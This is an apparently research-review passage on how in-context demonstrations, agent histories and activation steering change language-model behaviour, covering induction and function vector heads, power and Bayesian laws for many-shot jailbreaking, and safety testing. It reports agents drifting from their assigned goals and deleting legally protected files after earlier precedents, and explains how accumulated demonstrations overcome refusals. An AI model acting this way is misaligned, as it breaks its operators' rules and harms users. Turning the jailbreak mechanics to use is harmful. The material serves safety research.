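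One explanation is that the model adopts a character, such as a reckless adviser, and answers everything in that character. Liu and colleagues found some support for this, since a direct description of the behaviour could replace the examples. The idea also fits theories in which a model infers from its prompt who is speaking.

But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this for fine-tuned models. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and a score for how evil the answers were. Prompts that told a model to adopt an evil persona produced no such pattern. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5%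 on average.

If fine-tuning changed a model's whole character, the effect should not depend as much as Li and colleagues found on how close a question is to the training data. Their results make that explanation less likely for fine-tuning, but a prompt might still work by changing the model's character. Repeating their distance measurement with demonstrations in place of fine-tuning data would be a good test.

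### When an agent's own history acts as a demonstration

Demonstrations can enter a prompt without anyone planting them. An agent adds each action and its result to the prompt before choosing the next action, so its context fills up with examples of its own behaviour.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agents' main goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but they had to pursue profit for a while before returning to it. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they tended to keep pursuing it, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little.

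The original instruction was also further back in the prompt by then, so distance might have caused the drift. The researchers replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's responses with meaningless text. The more of these responses the context contained, the more the agents failed at their task. This suggests imitation, but copying nonsense is not quite the same as continuing to pursue an old goal. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

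Newer models resist this kind of drift better, but not reliably. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation and found that every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal through 30 steps of pressure. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift. In another test, the models produced the history themselves, pursuing profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start) to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched.

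Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, about hospital triage, so the trading results may reflect the task as much as the models.

An instruction to stay consistent with past actions can make a model much more likely to continue harmful ones. In *History Anchors* (2026), Rodríguez Salgado told 17 models that three harmful actions had already been taken and asked them to choose the next from two safe and two harmful options. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful option in 100 scenarios. When the prompt included a sentence requiring behaviour consistent with the history, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. When the history was harmless, the same sentence led to harmful choices at most 8% of the time in any model.

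The rates were lower for smaller models from the same companies, at 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% for GPT-5.4 mini and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. This resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily. But the added sentence is an explicit instruction, and the larger models may just be better at following them.

Even a failed action can serve as an example. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small-model agents that repeat a call immediately after it fails. Clearing the failed attempt from the context would remove the example, but also the information about what went wrong.

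Earlier correct actions can also lead a model to violate a policy. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested small models as agents that approve or refuse requests on a user's device. In one task, the agent had to delete old files but keep any under an active legal hold. The researchers compared two queues of ten items that differed only in the third, which was an ordinary file in one queue and a file whose legal hold had been lifted in the other. The agent could rightly delete either. In both queues, the seventh item was a file still on hold.

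The lifted hold made agents more likely to delete the protected file. Across three such tasks, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1% for Nemotron-3.5, the worst-affected model, and from 99.5% to 76.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. The rate fell in all 13 models, though in two the drop was small enough to be due to chance. These figures come from runs with reasoning switched off, using the sampling settings that showed the largest effect for each model, so they are closer to a worst case than a typical one. Refusals also gave limited protection against repeated requests. When the same request was made ten times, each in a new session, the worst-affected agent released the protected item at least once in about three quarters of cases.

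One correct deletion fits both the rule "delete files whose hold has been lifted" and the rule "delete files with a hold marking". The agents often behaved as if they had learned the second. To check that the agents were copying their own action, Tian and colleagues edited the history to show the agent skipping the earlier file. This made the agent more likely to skip the protected file too. The same edit to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested.

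Tian and colleagues asked some models to give a verdict before acting. Most of these models wrote that the protected item was allowed, so they broke the rule without identifying the action as a violation. Yet in two Qwen models, a simple classifier applied to the activations could tell protected items from ordinary ones equally well with and without the earlier deletion, so the activations still encoded the marking. The classifier did not compare protected items with items whose restriction had been lifted, so it cannot show whether the activations also encoded that the restriction was still in force.

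## Which parts of the network do the learning?

Only attention heads can carry information from the demonstrations to the prompt's last token, but GPT-3 has 9,216 of them. Researchers have proposed two main types that might be responsible for in-context learning. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Function vector heads help produce an activation that encodes the demonstrated task. Induction heads were the leading candidate until 2025, when ablation experiments suggested that few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function vector heads.

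### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A and has to predict the next one. An induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads in different layers, leads it to predict B:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the token after it. The activation of B now records that A came before it, and the activation of C records that B came before it.
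2. At the final A, the induction head compares the current token with those records. The record at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The head copies the identity of B to the final position, which makes B more likely as the next token.

The second step uses the first step's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues point out that the circuit works whatever A and B are. Because it follows a rule for handling repetition rather than a memorised list of common phrases, it also works on random strings.

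Random strings therefore make a good test for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and scored every head:

induction score = average, over the 50 tokens, of the attention from a token's second occurrence to the token that followed its first occurrence

A head that always attended to exactly the right place would score 1.

Literal copying cannot produce "fenêtre", which appears nowhere in the French prompt. Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same heads, or similar ones, also do a looser kind of copying. If something like A was followed by something like B earlier, the head makes B more likely after A. They found heads that seemed to do this, and suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

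"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 tests that each disabled a single attention head. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as a sudden jump in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the jump shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

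The ablations are strong evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning in small models that have attention heads but no feedforward layers. In small models with feedforward layers, the ablations show that induction heads contribute, but are weaker evidence that they account for most in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and any other component that formed at the same moment would have produced the same correlation. Olsson and colleagues called this evidence preliminary and indirect. They measured in-context learning by the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, a choice that turned out to matter a great deal.

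### How researchers find function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked whether the activation at the end of a few-shot prompt encodes the task itself. They averaged this activation in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms. They then added the average to the model's activation at one layer while the model processed a new word with no demonstrations. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

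To find out which heads were responsible, they used the patching test that Yin and Steinhardt later adopted, putting a head's average output from intact prompts into a run on a prompt with shuffled answers. The recovery gives each head a score, where P is the probability of the correct answer:

function vector score = P(shuffled prompt, with the head's average output from intact prompts put in) − P(shuffled prompt)

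If restoring one head raised the probability from 10% to 18%, for example, the score on that prompt would be 0.08. Todd and colleagues selected the heads with the highest average scores across prompts and tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

function vector = average output of head 1 + average output of head 2 + … + average output of the last selected head

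For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the model's 448 heads. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks before and after they added the function vector about a third of the way through the network. They tested only questions the model could answer with ten intact demonstrations, so 100% would mean full recovery.

| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers + vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations + vector |
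|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

A shuffled prompt still shows the format and the set of possible answers, which explains why the models do fairly well on it. It doesn't show the rule that links inputs to answers, so a head that carries only the format should score close to zero. With no demonstrations, the model has to get both the rule and the format from the vector, which may be why recovery is less complete.

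The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning "The word 'x' means", it gave an antonym of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The English–French vector sometimes led a model to translate a whole sentence, although the demonstrations contained only single words.

Adding a vector in the late layers has much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer itself. If they are right, the heads in the French example pass on something like "translate into French", and later layers turn "window" into "fenêtre".

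Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar conclusion without singling out any heads. They took the whole activation at the prompt's last token, at a chosen middle layer, as a "task vector". They ended the prompt with an unrelated word so that the real question couldn't influence the vector. They then ran the model on the real question alone and replaced the activation at the same layer with the task vector. Across 18 tasks and models of up to 30 billion weights, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal few-shot accuracy. Without demonstrations or the vector, they reached 10–20%.

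They also inserted the vector for one task while the prompt demonstrated another. In one test, the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense, and the vector was for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time. The model could still attend directly to the demonstrations in these tests, but mostly did not use them.

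These experiments show that a single vector can be sufficient for simple tasks. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers, and they warn that harder tasks may need more than one vector. Answering a harmful request usually takes paragraphs of text, so extending the result from antonyms to jailbreaks is a much larger extrapolation than extending it to another simple task, such as naming capital cities.

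### How demonstrations combine into one vector

Neither group explained how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a version of this idea. For each demonstration, they blocked attention so that the last token could receive information only from that demonstration and the question, and extracted a function vector. They then looked for the weighted sum of these vectors that came closest to the vector from the full prompt.

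In Gemma 2 2B, the match was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the vectors point in exactly the same direction). The reconstructed vectors also had most of the full vector's effect on the model's answers. Most prompts had 3 to 10 demonstrations, and a preliminary check on two tasks used up to 20.

On ordinary tasks, the function vector heads attended most to the latest demonstrations, though this preference weakened as the number of demonstrations grew. The heads also attended more to informative demonstrations. In a prompt about capitalising words, for instance, a word that is already in capitals fits both "capitalise" and "copy". When two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous in this way, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference was stronger when information could pass between demonstrations before the heads attended to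 them.

A preference for recent examples could help explain why Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations had the most effect at the end of the prompt. But Wang and colleagues studied simple word tasks, so the connection is only a guess.

### Which heads matter more?

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head directly in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, four GPT-2 models, and Llama 2 7B. They gave ten demonstrations per prompt. Of their 45 tasks, they used 26 to find function vector heads and the other 19 to measure accuracy.

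They first checked whether induction heads and function vector heads were distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated, since a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Disabling the strongest induction heads may therefore also disable some function vector heads.

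In their first ablations, Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap and disabled between 1% and 20% of heads. Disabling function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads, which reduced it more than disabling random heads. The difference between function vector heads and induction heads shrank as the number of disabled heads grew.

The second round disabled induction heads but left out any that were also among the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. Disabling induction heads now did almost no damage. In models with more than a billion weights, it did about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still made accuracy much worse, and the gap between the two widened with model size. So most of the damage from disabling induction heads in the first round came from heads that were also function vector heads.

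In models with more than 345 million weights, however, disabling induction heads reduced the fall in loss more than disabling function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, disabling either type had little more effect than disabling random heads.

The two mechanisms are also connected through training. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of the Pythia models and found that many heads that ended up as strong function vector heads had earlier been strong induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

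Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that heads first learn to copy, and training later turns them into function vector heads, which are more useful. This does not account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided between the two. In that case, function vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but disabling them did considerable damage. The researchers suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

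### How the choice of measure produced the disagreement

Olsson and colleagues were largely measuring something different from Yin and Steinhardt. Yin and Steinhardt consider this choice of measure the most important reason for the disagreement, though they also point to the overlap between the heads and to the small models used in earlier work.

Newer results help explain why the loss measure favours induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations in three models of about 3 billion weights and recorded the damage to predictions at each position in a text. Disabling function vector heads hurt predictions from early in the text, and the damage then stayed roughly level. Disabling induction heads did more and more damage as the text went on, presumably because a longer text contains more to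 copy.

The loss measure is the difference between the losses at two positions, so it can miss important heads if disabling them raises the loss about equally at both. If disabling a group of heads adds 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the measure does not change. If it adds 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the measure falls by 0.2.

Kapl and colleagues also found that the relative importance of function vector heads and induction heads depends on architecture. They compared a standard transformer, a model that began with four layers and grew during training by duplicating them, and a model that ran the same block of layers twice. Function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three, but the two models that reused layers relied more on induction heads than the standard one did. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve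 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. A finding about one architecture may therefore not apply to another, even when the models are the same size.

Which heads researchers identify as function vector heads also depends on the method they use. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on a task differs from their output on ordinary text. On one task, only two of its top ten heads were among those found with Todd and colleagues' method.

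Disabling a whole group of heads can also hide the opposing effects of its members. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied three small Pythia models and selected heads that were sensitive to the answers in the demonstrations. The models had to infer a hidden rule for labelling pairs of numbers "A" or "B". Some of the selected heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct label, while others, called cancellers, worked against it. Disabling the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

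In the smallest model, on one of the tasks, disabling the writer heads reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 0.25 nats, and disabling the canceller heads increased it by 0.29. Disabling both changed almost nothing, because the effects cancelled out. However, the models were not good at the tasks. This one was right only 54.6% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. The heads' roles also changed from task to task, and some cancellers helped the model produce antonyms. Removing a head because it works against the correct answer on one task could therefore make the model worse at another.

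### What induction heads still do

If induction heads matter so little for few-shot accuracy, adding more should not help much. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Some models saw only natural text, and others saw natural text mixed with repeated random sequences, which gave them extra practice at copying. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation.

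In the two smaller sizes, the extra practice made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. Few-shot results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On 19 simple tasks of the kind that Todd and colleagues used, the largest model trained on natural text alone did best. Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the change in the score on the simple tasks:

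| Model size | Natural text, induction heads disabled | Natural text, random heads disabled | With copying practice, induction heads disabled | With copying practice, random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text depended most on their induction heads, even at the sizes where models given copying practice had more of them. Sabry and Belz conclude that a component can be easy to detect in a model without contributing much to what the model does. This matters for safety work because a developer who finds a suspicious head has not yet shown that the behaviour depends on it.

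The evidence for this conclusion is messy. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on natural text had stronger and more numerous induction heads, so only the smaller models show a contrast between how visible these heads are and how much they matter. In the smallest model, disabling random heads raised the score by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. The study also compared induction heads only with random ones, so some of the damage from disabling induction heads may have come from those that were also function vector heads, as in Yin and Steinhardt's first round.

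But induction heads can do more than match a single token. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences in which the same token has different successors in different contexts. For example, a prompt might mix repetitions of "b c a" and "c b a", so that a follows c in one pattern and b follows it in the other. A simple induction head would attend to both successors and could not choose between them.

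Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights nevertheless learned to predict these sequences. Some of their induction heads, mostly in later layers, gradually came to attend to the successor from the right pattern. Heads in earlier layers kept attending to all the successors. When Saanum and colleagues disabled every induction head, the two smaller models predicted no better than chance and the largest predicted much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

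The adaptive heads depend on other heads, which Saanum and colleagues call context matching heads, to collect information about the preceding tokens. When one of these was disabled in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right pattern. The adaptive heads also worked on ordinary sentences. After a text that mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, one of them attended more to the city that fitted the rest of the sentence.

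These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's because the tasks are different. In Saanum and colleagues' sequences, the right answer is always in the prompt and the model has to find it, while in translation or antonym tasks the prompt usually doesn't contain the answer. Induction heads seem to matter most when a model can copy its answer, and function vector heads when it has to work the answer out from a rule.

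Many-shot jailbreaking probably involves both kinds of head. A model can copy the layout of earlier answers or a recurring insult, but not the answer to a harmful question that the prompt hasn't answered. If different heads handle copying and answering, that might explain why Llama often copied the "Answer:" format while refusing the request. To confirm this, researchers would have to disable each kind of head and see which behaviour disappeared.

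There may also be intermediate cases. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a three-stage process in which some heads turn tokens into abstract variables, others continue the pattern of variables, and a final group retrieves the matching token. The middle stage resembles induction but operates on roles in a pattern rather than particular words.

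### Do larger models work the same way?

The largest models in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison have about 7 billion weights. GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 25 times as many. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors also work in Llama 2 70B, but they did not compare function vectors with induction heads in that model. Yin and Steinhardt cite an earlier study in which removing induction heads from a model with 66 billion weights lowered few-shot accuracy. That study did not separate out the heads that also scored highly as function vector heads.

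The 2026 experiments on these heads did not use much larger models. The largest model that Kapl and colleagues tested had 3 billion weights, and Han-yu Wang's largest had 1.4 billion. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with about 2 billion. Most of the models in this research also had no safety training, so they had no refusals for demonstrations to override. The heads that support or oppose refusal have to be studied in other models.

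The trend in Yin and Steinhardt's data suggests that function vector heads matter even more in larger models. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it calls for caution because the smallest of their 12 models would have been a poor guide to the rest. In that model, which has 70 million weights, induction and function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, while in the larger models their effects were very different.

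Larger models may also be harder to study by disabling heads, because they have more spare components. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), disabling a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from repeated blocks of random tokens, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in the larger GPT-2 models, at 4.7% for GPT-2 medium and 3.6% for GPT-2 large. Induction heads copy by definition, so other heads must have taken over the copying. Disabling a few heads in a current model may therefore reveal very little, since even a behaviour as simple as copying can survive the loss of its five main heads in a 2019 model.

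### Can these heads explain the power law?

Anil and colleagues used a toy model to show how both kinds of head could produce the power law for demonstrations. In this model, everything that the demonstrations contribute has to pass through a single attention head. The head attends equally to each of n demonstrations, and also gives some attention to the token that marks the start of the text. Its output is then:

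output = c/(n + c) × (contribution of the start token) + n/(n + c) × (average contribution of the demonstrations)

The constant c is the weight of the start token relative to one demonstration. As n grows, the start token matters less and the output approaches a limit. The exponent of the power law depends on how fast the output approaches that limit. Anil and colleagues worked this out for two cases.

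In the first case, the prompt repeats the same thing, and the head might be an induction head. Every demonstration contributes exactly the same information, so only the start token keeps the output from reaching its limit. The start token's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which gives an exponent of 1.

The second case is an ordinary few-shot prompt, such as "banana: yellow", "grass: green", "blood: red", and the head resembles a function vector head. Each demonstration contributes something shared, "name the colour", and something of its own, such as "say yellow". The individual parts average out like random errors, shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. This is slower than the start token's decline, so it determines the overall rate and gives an exponent of ½. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations reduces the remaining distance to the limit to a quarter in the first case and to a half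 in the second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the network responds smoothly, so a small error in the head's output causes a proportionally small error in the probability of the harmful answer. The loss then follows the same power law, as long as that probability does not go to zero in the limit.

The derivation suggests one reason why safety training might make a behaviour harder to elicit without changing the exponent. In the toy model, the exponent comes entirely from averaging over demonstrations. Training that changed only how later layers respond to that average could make harmful answers less likely however many demonstrations the prompt contains, but they would still become more likely at the same rate as demonstrations were added.

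Anil and colleagues did not test the derivation experimentally, and there are reasons to doubt that it describes real models. It allows only two exponents and does not include model size, whereas the measured exponents were larger in the larger Claude 2.0 models. A mixture of the two cases could look like an exponent between ½ and 1 over a limited range, but the derivation would then no longer predict a specific exponent.

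The second case also has a mathematical problem. The 1/√n is the typical error for one set of demonstrations, but Anil and colleagues averaged their measurements over many sets. The errors push the probability up about as often as down, so to a first approximation they cancel, leaving a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The toy model might therefore predict an exponent of 1 for the measured average in both cases.

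The assumption of equal attention is only roughly right. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum, which supports the general account. But the attention heads they studied gave some demonstrations more weight than others, and they tested no more than 20 demonstrations. If a head attended almost entirely to the last few of several hundred demonstrations, the errors would stop averaging out and further demonstrations would add little.

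Researchers could run a direct test on an open-weight model by measuring the power law for harmful demonstrations, disabling the function vector heads, and measuring it again. They could do the same with induction heads and random heads for comparison. If the toy model is roughly right, disabling the heads that do the averaging should weaken the effect of added demonstrations far more than disabling random ones.

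## Does the model recognise a task it already knows?

Ablation can show which heads carry information about the demonstrations, but not why 100 demonstrations change a model's behaviour when 10 do not. One theory is that the model learned the behaviour in pretraining, along with many others, and that the demonstrations are evidence about which one fits the prompt. On this view, the French prompt makes "this is a list of translations" more probable than the alternatives, without teaching the model any French.

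### Demonstrations as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that models handle few-shot prompts with a skill they learn in pretraining, which is inferring the latent concept that links the parts of a document. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that can identify a biography from its first few words will predict the rest better, so pretraining favours models that make this kind of inference. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model can infer in the same way that a nationality comes next and answer "Polish".

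In their account, the prediction is an average over all the concepts the model has learned:

P(answer given prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer given concept and prompt) × P(concept given prompt)

If the demonstrations bring the probability of one concept close to 1, the model answers according to that concept, without any change to its weights.

However, prompts don't look like pretraining documents. A biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between demonstrations is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration provides more information about the concept than the joins obscure. The proof assumes that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple generators that move between hidden states and emit a token at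 each step. It also assumes that the model has fitted this text perfectly and that the prompt's concept is among those in the text.

Experiments to test this idea used small models trained on GINC, an artificial dataset of about 10 million tokens with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, when its transitions were random, and when the prompt used a concept that was absent from training. Like GPT-3, the small models were sensitive to the order of demonstrations, and in some settings they did worse with a few demonstrations than with none. Reordering the same four demonstrations could change the small models' accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

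LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, also learned in context. With the smallest vocabulary, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer. The theory therefore describes what a network computes but doesn't specify which components compute it.

### How many demonstrations should it take?

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of the concept after the demonstrations = odds before × likelihood ratio of each demonstration, multiplied together

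The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a demonstration is if the concept applies than if it doesn't. Suppose the odds that a prompt calls for an assistant who complies with everything start at 1 to 1,000, and each demonstration is twice as likely if that concept applies. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which makes them about even. Ten more bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

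Claude 2.0 needed far more than ten demonstrations before it complied with most harmful requests. Its starting odds may have been lower, but the total evidence also seems to grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each demonstration is independent evidence, and the fiftieth example of an assistant complying mostly repeats what the first 49 showed. One way to account for this is to have the total evidence, measured in log odds, grow as N^(1−α), where N is the number of demonstrations and α is a discount between 0 and 1.

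With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, and the hundredth demonstration adds about a twentieth as much as the first. The invented example then works out as follows:

| Demonstrations | Probability of the concept, no discount | Probability of the concept, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.9% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 12% |
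| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 95% |

In both columns, the probability barely changes at first and then rises quickly. A test that stopped at 25 demonstrations would show little wrong with the model in the last column.

### A rival to the power law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' rule to derive an alternative to the power law for demonstrations. With only two candidate tasks, it amounts to:

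odds of the demonstrated task = prior odds × (p₁ ÷ p₀)^(k × n)

n is the number of demonstrations, p₁ is the probability of a typical demonstration under the demonstrated task, and p₀ is its probability under the alternative. The efficiency k, which the researchers fit to the data, lets each demonstration count as more or less than one full update. Because k is the same for every demonstration, this law does not include the diminishing returns that α describes.

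Arora and colleagues object that the plain power law does not level off when there are few demonstrations. Its main term, C × n^(−a), grows without limit as n approaches zero, but a real model assigns a harmful answer some definite probability even with no demonstrations. They report that curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. They conclude that Anil and colleagues' toy model, in which everything passes through one attention head, cannot be the real mechanism because it predicts a plain power law.

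The objection to the plain law is sound, but it doesn't rule out the toy model. When there are few demonstrations, the start token can take nearly all of that head's attention, so the toy model can have a plateau too. It follows a power law only once n is large.

The differences in fit are also small. Across seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the average error, as a fraction of the average measured probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the plain power law. A logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation did best, at 0.160. Most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

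The Bayesian law extrapolated better, at least on toy models trained on GINC. When the researchers fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the plain power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve.

Its parameters are also easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that instruction training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviours. With enough demonstrations, the probability of the harmful task still rose to its maximum. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly raised the intercept. In the toy models, small amounts of fine-tuning also mainly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation also changed the probabilities within each task, including the one it was supposed to favour.

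### Adding steering to the equation

The most detailed test of the theory on real models comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which they first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. "Belief" here means the probability that a model's behaviour implies for a concept. Their equation, with some letters changed, is:

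log odds of the concept = b + s × m + g × N^(1−α)

- b is the log of the prior odds.
- m is the strength of any activation steering, and s is the effect of one unit of it.
- N is the number of demonstrations, g is the strength of their evidence, and α is the discount.

The probability of the behaviour is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise.

Steering appears as a change in the prior because it works the same way whatever the prompt contains. To make a steering vector for a character, Bigelow and colleagues ran the model on questions followed by the answer that fits the character, then on questions followed by the other answer. The vector is the average activation at one layer in the first case minus the average in the second. If the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, moving a fixed distance along it should add a fixed amount to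 the log odds.

The experiments used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fitted a character with the trait or belief was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, so a model couldn't match the character by agreeing with everything. Another task used sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" switched around. Prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations.

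Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to average behaviour and tested it on data they had left out. On the five characters, predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The correlation was 0.96 on the switched labels and 0.87 on traits that models readily show anyway, such as an interest in science. It was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the characters after only a few examples.

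The equation also predicts the turning point, where the odds are even:

turning point = (−(b + s × m) ÷ g)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

In the invented example with α = 0.5, the turning point is about 100 demonstrations. Steering that cancels half of the initial log odds against the concept lowers the turning point to about 25, so a modest change to the activations can replace many demonstrations. Predicted and measured turning points correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

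These correlations are impressive, but they come from a narrow test. Bigelow and colleagues held out particular steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at them from its behaviour at the others. They did not predict behaviour on a new task from old ones, or on long prompts from short ones. The equation also fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual responses. It fails under strong steering, because answers then drift towards 50% even after many demonstrations. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

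### What a predicted turning point could do for safety testing

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting these sudden changes could become an essential safety tool. A tester who stopped at 16 demonstrations would have seen no harmful answers about violence from Claude 2.0, and would have had no warning that 128 could produce them. With access to answer probabilities, the tester could fit the equation while the harmful answer was still rare, estimate the turning point, and check whether a prompt that long fits in the model's context window.

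The main weakness of this plan is its sensitivity to α. If the true value in the invented example were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the turning point would move from about 100 demonstrations to about 310, and a tester using short prompts might not be able to tell the two values apart. Steering might work better. A tester could steer the model towards the harmful behaviour at several strengths, find the turning point at each with fairly short prompts, and extrapolate to estimate the turning point without steering. This is closer to what Bigelow and colleagues tested, since they predicted results at one steering strength from results at others.

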